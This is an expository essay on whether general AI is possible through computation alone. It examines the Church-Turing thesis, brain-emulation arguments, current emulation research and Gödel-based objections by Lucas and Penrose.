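# Whether general AI can be built from computation alone, and what "you cannot prove a negative" shows

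## What is claimed when general AI is called possible or impossible

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is an artificial system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Definitions differ, which explains part of the disagreement over general AI. A computer only computes, which means that it turns symbols or numbers into other symbols or numbers, step by step, by fixed rules. Philosophers, mathematicians and engineers have argued for decades about whether computing could ever be enough for general AI.

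The argument is often much shorter. In an invented exchange, one person says that a model with a trillion parameters can never match a brain with a hundred trillion synapses, because the model only computes. The other answers, "You cannot prove a negative."

A neuron is a nerve cell that sends a signal when the signals it receives from other cells are strong enough. A synapse is a connection through which one neuron signals to another. The model in the exchange is an artificial neural network, a large piece of arithmetic loosely patterned on such cells, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. The substrate of a process is the physical material that carries it out, such as neurons or silicon chips.

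The first speaker has given two reasons, and they have different implications. A hundred times more parameters would fix the problem if the model is just too small, in which case computation as such is no obstacle, but no number of parameters would help if the problem is that the model only computes, and the hundred trillion synapses would then be irrelevant. The argument from size also works only if a parameter and a synapse do comparable work and ability depends on how many there are. The argument from "only computes" works only if the brain does something other than computing, or something in addition to it. That is hard to check, partly because philosophers still dispute what distinguishes things that compute from things that don't; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) begins with the difference between a calculator and a rock.

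The second speaker has changed the subject to proof. Even if the slogan is right, the first speaker's claim could still be true, since lacking a proof does not make a claim false. The slogan also does not settle which speaker owes the other reasons. And neither speaker has said what "match" means or how strong "never" is meant to be.

### Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

"It only computes" has an exact meaning that predates the electronic computer. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compared a person calculating on paper to a very simple machine. (The *Entscheidungsproblem*, or "decision problem", is a question in logic that Turing answered in the paper.) The machine has a tape divided into squares, each blank or bearing one symbol, and it scans one square at a time. It also has a finite number of internal conditions, now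 usually called states. The current state and the scanned symbol together determine what the machine does next, and its only possible actions are to write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change state.

Turing's first example machine uses four states to print 0 and 1 alternately forever. In state one it prints 0, moves right and enters state two. In state two it moves right and enters state three. In state three it prints 1, moves right and enters state four. In state four it moves right and returns to state one. The digits fall on every other square because Turing preferred to keep the squares between them free for rough notes.

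He then showed how to write any such table of rules as a string of symbols, and described a single machine that reads the string from its tape and computes whatever a machine with those rules would compute. This universal machine is the basic logical model of nearly every digital computer since. Given enough memory and time, one digital computer can compute whatever another can, so a dispute about what computers could ever do is mostly a dispute about programs. This applies to neural networks too, because a Turing machine could carry out their multiplications and additions, though extremely slowly.

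Jack Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), calls a method "effective" if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives its result in finitely many steps, can be carried out by a person with only paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person could calculate by such a method. Alonzo Church reached an equivalent claim by a different route in the same year as Turing. Turing thought that arguments for the thesis were ultimately appeals to intuition, but Saul Kripke and some others have since argued that it can be proved. The strongest evidence for it is that every attempt to make the informal idea exact has produced the same class of functions.

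People on both sides of the AI dispute read more into the Church-Turing thesis than it contains, as Copeland complained in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*. The thesis concerns what a person can do by rote. It leaves open whether some other machine, or some biological organ, can produce results that no Turing machine can. So the thesis alone does not imply that a computer can do whatever a brain does. That conclusion requires a much stronger claim about physics, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, distinguish the thesis from the principle and call the principle a conjecture about physics. They are right that it is a conjecture, whether or not their argument that general AI is impossible succeeds.

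The condition that a method demand no insight applies to whoever carries out the steps and doesn't limit what the steps can achieve. The opposite misreading is to conclude that a computer, because it can only follow such methods, can never produce anything insightful. A clerk who knew nothing of chess could work through a chess program by hand and, given many lifetimes, arrive at a move that beats a grandmaster.

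### "At least one" and "none"

To call general AI possible is to claim that at least one program would do. To call it impossible is to claim that no program would. Let p stand for any program, and let G(p) mean that a computer running p is generally intelligent. Then:

- Possible: ∃p G(p), "there is at least one p such that G(p)".
- Impossible: ∀p ¬G(p), "for every p, not G(p)".

Each claim is the exact denial of the other, so once G has a fixed meaning, one of them is true. A "none" claim is a universal negative.

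Turing encoded each machine's table of rules as a single whole number (for the machine that prints 0 and 1, it begins 3133253117), so the possible programs form an endless numbered list. The "none" claim covers every program on that list, including those that nobody will ever write. Each failure rules out one program, so even when every program so far has failed, infinitely many remain. Ruling them all out requires a reason that applies to programs as such.

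The "at least one" claim does not imply that present designs will lead to general AI, that the program is a neural network, or that anyone will find it. A researcher can think today's language models are a dead end and still hold that general AI is possible. The first speaker's remark was about a model with a trillion parameters, so even if it is entirely correct, it doesn't show anything about the other programs on the list.

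### Three strengths of "impossible"

The word "cannot" covers very different obstacles. *Varieties of Modality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) gives examples, including that no one can be both a bachelor and married, that nothing can travel faster than light, and that one cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour. The meanings of the words rule out a married bachelor, and a law of nature rules out faster-than-light travel. The one-hour crossing is impossible only because nobody has built a plane that fast.

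Applied to general AI, these become three claims over shorter and shorter lists of programs:

- *Impossible by logic*: no program at all would do, because the supposition that one did would lead to a contradiction.
- *Impossible by physical law*: no program would do that a machine obeying the laws of nature could run.
- *Impossible in practice*: no program would do that people could find and run with the knowledge, data, time and resources they could ever have.

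If general AI is logically impossible, the weaker claims of impossibility are also true, but they do not imply that it is logically impossible. "Impossible in principle" usually means impossible by logic or by physical law.

An example from the philosophy of mind shows how far apart these can be. Imagine a table that lists every possible typed conversation of up to a thousand characters and, beside each, a reply that a competent person might give. With thirty characters to choose from, there are about 30¹⁰⁰⁰ such conversations, or roughly 10¹⁴⁷⁷. The table is finite, so a program that looks up replies in it is on Turing's list, and there is no contradiction in the program replying as well as a person. But the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and no machine built from them could store the table. Because such a program is logically possible, an argument from logic alone against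 general AI has to concern an unlimited range of tasks or define intelligence by something besides the replies.

Something can be impossible in practice only for now, like the London flight, or permanently. Someone who calls general AI impossible in practice, and means more than "not yet", is claiming that the needed knowledge or resources will always be unavailable. Landgrebe and Smith make a claim of this permanent kind, although their phrase "mathematically impossible" sounds like a claim of logic. They argue that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions for the workings of the brain, but they do not hold that those workings would be uncomputable once known. They add that computing speed and hardware are irrelevant to their argument.

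### What counts as intelligence

G is still undefined, and its possible definitions differ considerably. Some are based on performance, so that a system is intelligent if it can do certain things, however it does them. Others are based on how the system works inside or what it is made of.

Morris and colleagues take the performance view in their 2023 scheme, which grades AI systems by the depth and breadth of their abilities. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they hold as a principle that capabilities matter and the processes behind them do not. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also uses the breadth and depth of human cognitive skills, and adapts a model from human intelligence testing to score systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% is general AI. The researcher François Chollet objects to counting skills and prefers to measure how efficiently a system acquires new ones. In *Definitional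 alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) reasonably treats that as a separate family of definition. For the question of computation, though, it is closer to the performance view, because an observer can measure learning from outside without knowing what the learner is made of.

Performance definitions are only as clear as their list of tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, points out that "human-level" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which humans, which tasks and what resources. The phrase "able to solve any problem" is worse. Some classes of problem have no general solving procedure, so that definition makes general AI logically impossible, but only trivially, since no person is known to meet the standard either. Majumdar proposes defining generality relative to a set of tasks, the frequency μ with which each task τ occurs, a scoring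 rule Π and a budget of resources B. The generality of a system A is then its average score, E[Π(τ, A; B)], over tasks drawn with frequency μ. Even if one rejects this formula, the claim that general AI is possible or impossible has no truth value until someone specifies these four things, at least roughly.

Constitution definitions come from a different worry. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, distinguish "human-level" intelligence (thinking as well as people do) from "human-like" intelligence (thinking in the way people do), and say a system could have either without the other. They object that a test score mixes a system's capacity with what it has already encountered, since an adult can fail questions on an unfamiliar subject without being stupid. Their definition therefore lists features of internal organisation, such as built-in directives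 and a layer that coordinates specialised parts.

These two kinds of definition can lead to opposite conclusions about the same machines, even when both sides agree on what the machines can do. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that general AI already exists. They judge by tiers of behaviour, and Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, summarising their case, reports that leading language models already meet the first two, which are ordinary conversation and expert work such as gold-medal results in olympiads. Subasioglu and Subasioglu, in a revision of their paper, answer that performance cannot settle the question. By their standard general AI does not yet exist, because present systems lack the required organisation or only approximate it.

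The same thing happens with "impossible". A constitution definition need not exclude computers, since Subasioglu and Subasioglu intend their features to run on silicon. But if someone defines intelligence as a property of living tissue, then "no computer can be intelligent" is true by definition, and an employer or a government can learn nothing from it about what computers will be able to do.

Consciousness, or subjective experience, is a separate matter from intelligence. In philosophy, a "zombie" is an imagined being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. Such a being would be intelligent by any performance definition. It counts against machine intelligence only if intelligence requires experience, which Subasioglu and Subasioglu decline to assume, despite their interest in inner workings. In ordinary talk, people easily confuse the two. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming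 “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who finds that many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence, or to ask whether a machine is conscious or has a soul.

Below, intelligence means the ability to do things, unless a view depends on another sense. Four views then compete:

- **Computation is enough:** at least one program would do, because a computer can in principle reproduce whatever a brain does.
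- **Mathematical logic rules it out:** theorems about the limits of formal systems show that human thought outruns every program.
- **Intelligence needs a living body or brain:** the substrate, or the life that goes with it, does work that no program can replace.
- **Human intelligence cannot be modelled or learned:** whatever programs may exist in theory, nobody could ever obtain the right one.

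## The view that computation is enough

The main argument that some program would be generally intelligent starts from human beings, who already are:

1. Human brains produce general intelligence.
2. A brain is a finite physical system, and whatever it contributes to behaviour, it contributes by physical processes.
3. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as closely as anyone cares to specify.
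4. A close enough simulation of a brain, receiving inputs and sending outputs as a brain does, would do the same intellectual tasks.

It follows that at least one program would do, on any performance definition of intelligence that people themselves meet.

The philosopher David Chalmers defends a more ambitious version in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it "before long" (meaning within centuries), and that an emulated brain would be a human-level AI. The second step is a prediction about what people will be able to do. It could be false even if all four numbered premises are true, and most objections to the brain argument are objections to that prediction.

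### How secure the premises are

Premise 1 is empirical and hardly controversial. Someone who thinks the rest of the body contributes to intelligence can extend the premise to the whole organism, which is also finite and physical, though the simulation would then have to be larger.

Premise 2 is empirical too. Chalmers supports it by pointing out that every organ appears to consist of parts that interact according to laws, and that the brain shows no sign of being an exception. Anyone who denies it must hold that something non-physical changes what people say and do. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence for this much stronger claim. He doesn't think the question is entirely settled, however. If premise 2 is false, a computer might still be able to imitate the non-physical process, but the argument would give no reason to expect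 it. Landgrebe and Smith, the most determined recent opponents of general AI, accept premise 2 and call themselves strict materialists.

If intelligence means performance, Premise 4 is close to true by definition, though how much detail a simulation needs to be "close enough" is an empirical question. Small errors in a simulated brain would probably grow, and its thoughts would soon differ from those of the person it copied, but the premise doesn't require them to match. A mathematician who drinks an extra cup of coffee will also think different thoughts that afternoon and can still do mathematics. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object that a system could behave exactly like a person and still lack a mind, but that is an objection to defining intelligence as performance.

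That leaves premise 3, which is a conjecture.

### Deutsch's principle

Premise 3 is a slightly relaxed form of the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) defined a "perfect simulation" of a physical system as a program that makes a computer indistinguishable from the system to anyone who can only prepare inputs and measure outputs. Any experiment has the same possible results, with the same probabilities, on both. The principle is that a single universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could really exist. Deutsch also required the computer to work by "finite means", by which he meant that it proceeds in steps, each step changes only a finite part of the computer and depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the steps has a finite description.

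Turing's machine fails this test in classical physics, where a quantity such as position can take any value in a continuous range. There are more such values than finite strings of symbols, so most starting states have no exact description that would fit on the machine's tape. Deutsch therefore defined a universal quantum computer, whose memory obeys quantum mechanics, and argued that what physicists knew of nature was consistent with the claim that this computer could perfectly simulate every real finite system.

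The conclusion still applies to ordinary computers, because the brain argument needs only a good approximation. Deutsch also held that his quantum computer computes exactly the same functions from whole numbers to whole numbers as a Turing machine does. Its advantage is speed on certain tasks. So even if quantum effects turn out to matter in the brain, an ordinary computer could calculate their consequences to any accuracy, though perhaps extremely slowly.

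Deutsch regarded the principle as empirical and compared it to the third law of thermodynamics, by which no finite process can cool anything to absolute zero. No thermometer can refute that law directly, because none can tell zero from a temperature very slightly above it. Similarly, nobody could confirm that an object is impossible to simulate by trying every program, because there are infinitely many. Physicists would instead give up the principle if a well-tested theory contradicted it, a possibility Deutsch did not consider paradoxical. His example is an imaginary device, unlike any known to physicists, that reports within a fixed time whether any given program will ever finish, which no Turing machine can do for all programs.

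Deutsch thought his principle was the physical assertion underlying the Church-Turing thesis. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* calls this a mistake. That criticism seems right, so the strong evidence for the thesis is not evidence about neurons.

If premise 3 is false, the effect on the brain argument depends on where the premise fails. The argument needs the principle only for brains, so a failure in some exotic object far from biology would not affect it. But the argument fails if the brain itself relies on a process that no program can reproduce, as the physicist Roger Penrose believes. Chalmers replies that engineers might then build machines that exploit the same process. Such machines would do something besides computing, so this reply supports the possibility of general AI but not the view that computation is enough. That view could still be true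 if some quite different program can do the same tasks without copying the brain.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Premises 3 and 4 are easier to judge for one neuron than for a whole brain. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) describes a thought experiment in which silicon chips replace a person's neurons, starting with a single neuron. Small converters turn the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital form, the chip works out what the neuron would have done, and other converters turn the result back into electrical and chemical output. The neighbouring cells receive the same signals as before, so they and the person carry on as before.

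Next, a chip replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips can exchange digital signals without converters between them. This continues until chips have replaced every neuron and any other cells that turn out to matter, such as glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. The resulting person behaves just like the original.

Chalmers offered this as an argument about conscious experience, not ability. He stipulates that each chip has the input-output function of the neuron it replaces, so behaviour stays the same, and asks whether experience would fade along the way. He finds that implausible because someone halfway through the process, watching a basketball game, would sincerely describe bright red uniforms while experiencing a tepid pink. That person would reason perfectly well but be wrong about all his experiences. Chalmers presents this as a plausibility argument rather than a conclusive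 proof.

The stipulation matters most for the question of ability. If a chip could do one neuron's job, and the same is true for the neuron's neighbours, it is hard to deny that chips could do the job of all of them. Someone who rejects that premise should be able to name something a single neuron does that no chip could compute. Candidates include growing new connections and responding to hormones and to chemicals that drift through the surrounding tissue. Each of these makes the chip's task larger, but none is obviously impossible to compute.

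Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that Chalmers's principle about consciousness could be true even if no suitable chips are possible. The laws of nature may allow only neurons, glia and similar materials to have the organisation that a conscious system needs. A similar restriction might apply to ability, and it would be a serious problem for a chip that has to sit in living tissue and exchange chemicals with neighbouring cells in real time. It is less of a problem for a program, which can run slowly and in a warehouse.

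### The universal approximation theorem

The mathematics of neural networks supports this view in a different way. In 1989, George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with a single layer of units between its input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, if it has enough units.

In symbols, let f be any continuous function that turns a list x of n numbers into a list of m numbers. Let K be a closed and bounded region of possible inputs, and let ε be a margin of error, as small as one likes. Let σ be any continuous curve that is not a polynomial. Then there are a number of units k and tables of numbers A, b and C such that

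g(x) = C · σ(A·x + b) and sup_{x∈K} ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε.

Here g is the network. Each of its k units multiplies the inputs by its own row of weights in A, adds its constant from b, and applies the curve σ to the result. The table C combines the units' results into the output. The expression with "sup" is the largest error anywhere in K.

Approximating f(x) = x² to within 0.01 for x between 0 and 1 shows why this works. If σ is a steep S-shaped curve, each unit acts almost like a step, staying near 0 up to some point and near 1 after it, and C sets the step's height. A staircase of a hundred steps, each 0.01 wide, can stay within 0.01 of the curve everywhere. But a grid this fine has a million cells over three inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ over fifty. Networks can use far fewer units when the function has regularities to exploit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any. For behaviour that depends on many inputs,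 it therefore establishes little more on its own than the lookup table of conversations did.

Defenders of neural networks conclude that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the ability of networks to represent functions is not the bottleneck, but they name three limits of the universal approximation theorem. It does not guarantee that training on a finite set of examples will find the right values for the parameters A, b and C. It covers only fixed functions on bounded regions, whereas living things face open and shifting circumstances. It also applies only if there is a stable function to approximate.

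The point about training is correct, so the theorem is not evidence that present methods will succeed. It doesn't affect the claim that a suitable network exists. The other two limits are less convincing. A person may answer the same question differently on different days, so there is no fixed function from question to answer. But there could still be a fixed function from everything that has happened to the person so far to what they do next, or to the probabilities of what they might do. A lifetime of sights and sounds is a very long input, but it is bounded.

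### Objections to the argument from physics

Landgrebe and Smith published these remarks in October 2026 together with a reply to the brain argument itself. They reconstruct the argument in the language of quantum mechanics, where the state of an isolated system changes over time t according to

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ).

H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies of the system's parts and of their interactions, and ħ is a constant of nature. Applying U(t) to the starting state gives the state at time t. So if the brain is a physical system of this kind, a universal quantum computer can calculate what it will do.

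They call Deutsch's principle a conjecture, which Deutsch would not have disputed. They also say that physics does not support it, because physicists' models of nature are very incomplete and mostly suit artificial or idealised settings. But those are gaps in human knowledge, and the principle is about which programs exist, whether or not anyone knows how to write them. To cast real doubt on it, they would need a physical process that seems uncomputable even when fully described, and they don't claim to have one.

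Their objection about knowledge is harder to answer. The formula is useful only to someone who has H and the starting state. For a brain, Landgrebe and Smith say, these would have to cover roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can write down such an H or measure such a state. A defender can answer that tracking every particle is surely unnecessary, just as an engineer can predict a pendulum's motion without tracking its atoms. That is plausible, but nobody yet knows which details of a brain can be left out. Even if the objection succeeds, it counts only against Chalmers's prediction that people will be able to emulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith write that simulability in principle is compatible with their thesis.

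They also argue that an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment, since it would reproduce only one of the many possible courses of events. This is true but does not seem to matter much, because a living brain isn't a predictive model of its whole environment either. Landgrebe and Smith say that brains nevertheless respond adequately to situations they were not prepared for, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. By their own account, then, a simulation that responded to new inputs as the brain would is intelligent. It would have to capture how the brain would react to inputs it never received, so even a very detailed recording of past activity would not be enough.

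### General AI without a copied brain

A defender can also drop the idea of copying the brain. The brain argument is meant to show that a suitable program exists, and it does not imply that a simulated brain is the only such program or the easiest to find. Chalmers lists other routes: writing the program directly (which he doubts will work), training a system that learns, and evolving programs through variation and selection.

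Chalmers supports them with an argument from evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He notes that an opponent could reply that evolution needed an enormously complex history or enormous luck. The reply about luck is hard to dismiss, because anyone asking the question must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, however unlikely that was.

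Under premise 4, an accurate copy of a brain would do what a brain does. There is no such guarantee for a system that reaches its abilities in some other way, so only its performance can show whether it is generally intelligent. The brain argument also does not answer Landgrebe and Smith's separate argument against learned systems.

### How far brain emulation has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by any means, and "emulation" for one that produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it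 was missing. Premise 4 is about emulation in this sense.

An emulation requires a map of the brain's connections, recordings of the living brain's activity, and a computer model that fits both. Mapping has advanced furthest in the fruit fly. Researchers fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Dorkenwald, Schlegel and their colleagues published the complete wiring diagram of an adult female's brain in 2024, and a diagram of the male brain and nerve cord followed in 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on the adult wiring have correctly predicted neural responses and the roles of circuits in feeding and grooming. Some people have evidently claimed more than that, since a 2026 article in The Verge, cited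 in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026), was headlined "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer".

Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Recording neural activity is further behind, because no one has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, even at low speed.

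Computers, by contrast, can already run very large models. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an earlier network of 1.86 billion neurons on Japan's K computer took about 41 minutes to simulate one second. In November 2025 Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a model of the whole mouse cortex that runs on Fugaku, a newer Japanese supercomputer. The model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on it and co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, told GeekWire that the model divides each neuron into hundreds of interacting compartments and takes at most 32 seconds to simulate one second.

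The model cannot rewire its connections as a brain does. It lacks neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond) and detailed sensory input. The animation in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex at rest. Arkhipov warned that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

In September 2026 a Chinese group simulated as many neurons and synapses as a human brain has. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Each neuron is very simple. It adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses the total, and fires if the total gets high enough. The group used brain scans to set how many neurons each small region received and how likely regions were to connect, but a random number generator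 produced the individual synapses, so the model does not reproduce any particular person's wiring. To save memory, the program can discard the synapses and regenerate the same ones whenever a neuron fires. The synapses never change, because in the group's view biologists know too little about how they change across the whole brain. Feng and colleagues report firing patterns under normal and epileptic conditions, and the model does no intellectual task.

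Adding neurons to such models may not help much at present. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* describes a model of rat cortex with 4.2 million detailed neurons, and its reviewers noted that a much smaller part of the model could probably have given the same results.

The main shortage is of measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers rarely have a wiring map and activity recordings from the same animal, and that the maps usually omit the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Some of these practical obstacles may be permanent. Mapping dead tissue is slow and costly, but physical constraints make it much harder to record every neuron of a living mammal. Someone who thinks that nobody will ever emulate a human brain can reasonably cite these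 obstacles, but they do not suggest that a correct emulation would fail to think.

The nearest thing to a test of the principle is the attempt to emulate the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only a few hundred neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, and four decades later the models reproduce only some of its behaviours. Recordings still cover only about half of the worm's neurons at a time, and the chemical signals between them remain largely unmeasured, so the models' failures don't yet show that neurons do something no program captures. If biologists one day measure everything in the worm that could plausibly matter, and the emulation still doesn't behave like a worm, that will be strong evidence against premise 3 or premise 4.

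## The view that mathematical logic rules it out

Some philosophers and mathematicians think that logic has already refuted the brain argument. They argue that a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 proves that mathematicians can do something no program can. If they are right, either the mind is not wholly physical or the brain is a physical system that no computer can simulate, so premise 2 or premise 3 is false.

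### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

A formal system is a set of rules for proving statements mechanically. It has a fixed list of symbols, a grammar that determines which strings of symbols are statements, some starting statements called axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Someone who didn't know what the symbols meant could check it. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement it can express.

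Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that for any consistent formal system F that covers the whole numbers with addition and multiplication, there is a true statement of arithmetic, G(F), that F cannot prove.

Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores a text as one long number. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation, and there is an arithmetical formula Proof(p, n) that is true exactly when p is the code number of a proof in F of the statement with code number n.

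The next step produces a statement about itself without using the word "this". Some formulas have a blank, such as "x is even". Let D(x) be the formula "no number is the code of a proof of the statement that results from putting x into the blank of formula number x". D has a code number too, d. Now put d into D's blank. The result is about the statement that one gets by putting d into the blank of formula number d. But formula number d is D, so that statement is the very one just constructed. This is G(F), and F can prove that

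G(F) ↔ ¬∃p Proof(p, ⌜G(F)⌝),

where the corner brackets stand for "the code number of". G(F) is true exactly when F has no proof of it.

If F had a proof of G(F), that proof could be checked by arithmetic within F, so F could also prove that a proof of G(F) exists. That statement is the negation of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it has no proof of G(F), and G(F) is true.

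The last paragraph showed that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and that condition is essential. Let Con(F) be the arithmetical statement that F is consistent. The reasoning in the last paragraph is elementary enough to formalize in F, so F proves Con(F) → G(F). If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G(F), which no consistent F can do. Therefore no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

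### Lucas's argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas used the first theorem to argue that no machine is a complete model of a mind. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some machine can do everything a certain mind can do, including arithmetic.
2. The machine follows definite rules, so the arithmetical statements it can ever produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
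3. If F is consistent, the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
5. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the supposition was false.

Engineers could add G(F) to the machine's axioms, but the new machine would have its own Gödel sentence. The same would happen if they programmed it to keep adding Gödel sentences forever, because a finite rule would generate the additions, so Gödel's construction would still apply to the enlarged system. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent names a machine and Lucas then finds something it cannot do.

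According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, a successful argument of this kind would show that no machine could have the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle. But a machine might fall only slightly short. Lucas accepts that a machine could imitate any particular piece of mental behaviour and surpass people in most respects, and that the question it cannot answer is rather trivial.

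### What the argument assumes about people

Step 4 is the weak point. Hilary Putnam observed in 1960 that a person can prove only that G(F) is true *if F is consistent*, which F can prove too. The person can establish more than F can only by also knowing that F is consistent.

For some machines, nobody knows whether they are consistent. One example is a machine that proves theorems from the usual axioms of arithmetic and also searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If it ever finds one, it asserts that 0 = 1. The machine is consistent only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not proved. Until they do, Lucas cannot win his game against this machine.

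Confidence in a system's axioms is not enough either. The logician Gottlob Frege was confident in his until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902. Using Lucas's method, Frege would have declared his system's Gödel sentence true. It would have been false, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, and a Gödel sentence is true only if the system cannot prove it.

If F captures everything a person can prove, then knowing that F is consistent means knowing that one's own reasoning is consistent. Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, in which case the theorem would not apply to them. Lucas replies that people withdraw their contradictions as mistakes when they notice them, whereas any statement can be proved in an inconsistent system. He concedes that there is no absolute proof of consistency, but thinks that people may assert their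 own consistency on informal grounds and must assume it in order to think at all.

These are reasonable grounds for trusting human reasoning in general, but they don't provide the knowledge that step 4 requires. Frege was good at telling true statements from false ones even though his axioms were inconsistent. And if informal grounds are good enough for a person, they should be good enough for a machine. A program can report, without a proof, that arithmetic is very probably consistent. Lucas would answer that the program's opinions also follow rules, so one can construct a Gödel sentence for its opinions and proofs together. That is correct, but a person could see that this sentence is true only by knowing that everything the program will ever assert, including its guesses, is consistent, which is even harder to know.

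Eleven years before Lucas, Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) answered a similar argument, which Turing called "the mathematical objection". He accepted that every particular machine has such limits, but pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them, and that people often give wrong answers too. He added that a person who finds a question that one machine gets wrong has outdone only that machine, and there may be a cleverer one. Lucas can fairly reply that he needs to show only that each machine differs from a mind, which he can do one machine at a time, but he has no comparable reply to the point that people may have limits too.

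It is easy to write a true sentence that a particular person cannot consistently assert. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Anyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it. Few people would conclude from this that Lucas lacks a kind of intelligence that his readers have.

In 1967, Paul Benacerraf drew the more modest conclusion from Gödel's work that perhaps a person can be a machine, but cannot know both which machine they are and that it proves only truths. This limit on self-knowledge would be compatible with the view that computation is enough. No mathematician has ever seen a complete description of the rules by which their own brain works, let alone checked it for consistency.

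### Penrose's two arguments

Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and extended it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His basic conclusion is that mathematicians do not establish truths by following an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics of the second book, observes that none of them disputed this. They did not need to, because mathematicians could still be following an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that nobody could know to be sound. Penrose accepts that both are logically possible but argues that neither is plausible.

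He argues that mathematicians don't follow an unsound algorithm, because their errors are correctable. They measure their work against an ideal standard of proof, and with enough time they can normally tell whether an argument meets it. He asks how computers could strive towards an ideal that is beyond computation. But programs can approach such ideals too. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt, but a program that runs others for longer and longer will correctly identify more and more of the ones that halt. Someone who saw only its successes might think it was using insight to approach the full answer.

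The other possibility goes back to Gödel, who could not rule out a sound machine that proves exactly what human mathematicians can prove. He allowed that such a machine might even turn up in the course of research, although no human could ever see that it was sound. Penrose finds this far-fetched because advanced mathematics did nothing for our remote ancestors, so natural selection would not have favoured such a mechanism. He thinks selection must have favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he believes is not computational. He seems right that selection favoured a general capacity, but a capacity to learn and reason would have been just as useful to those ancestors if it was computational, so selection could have favoured that too.

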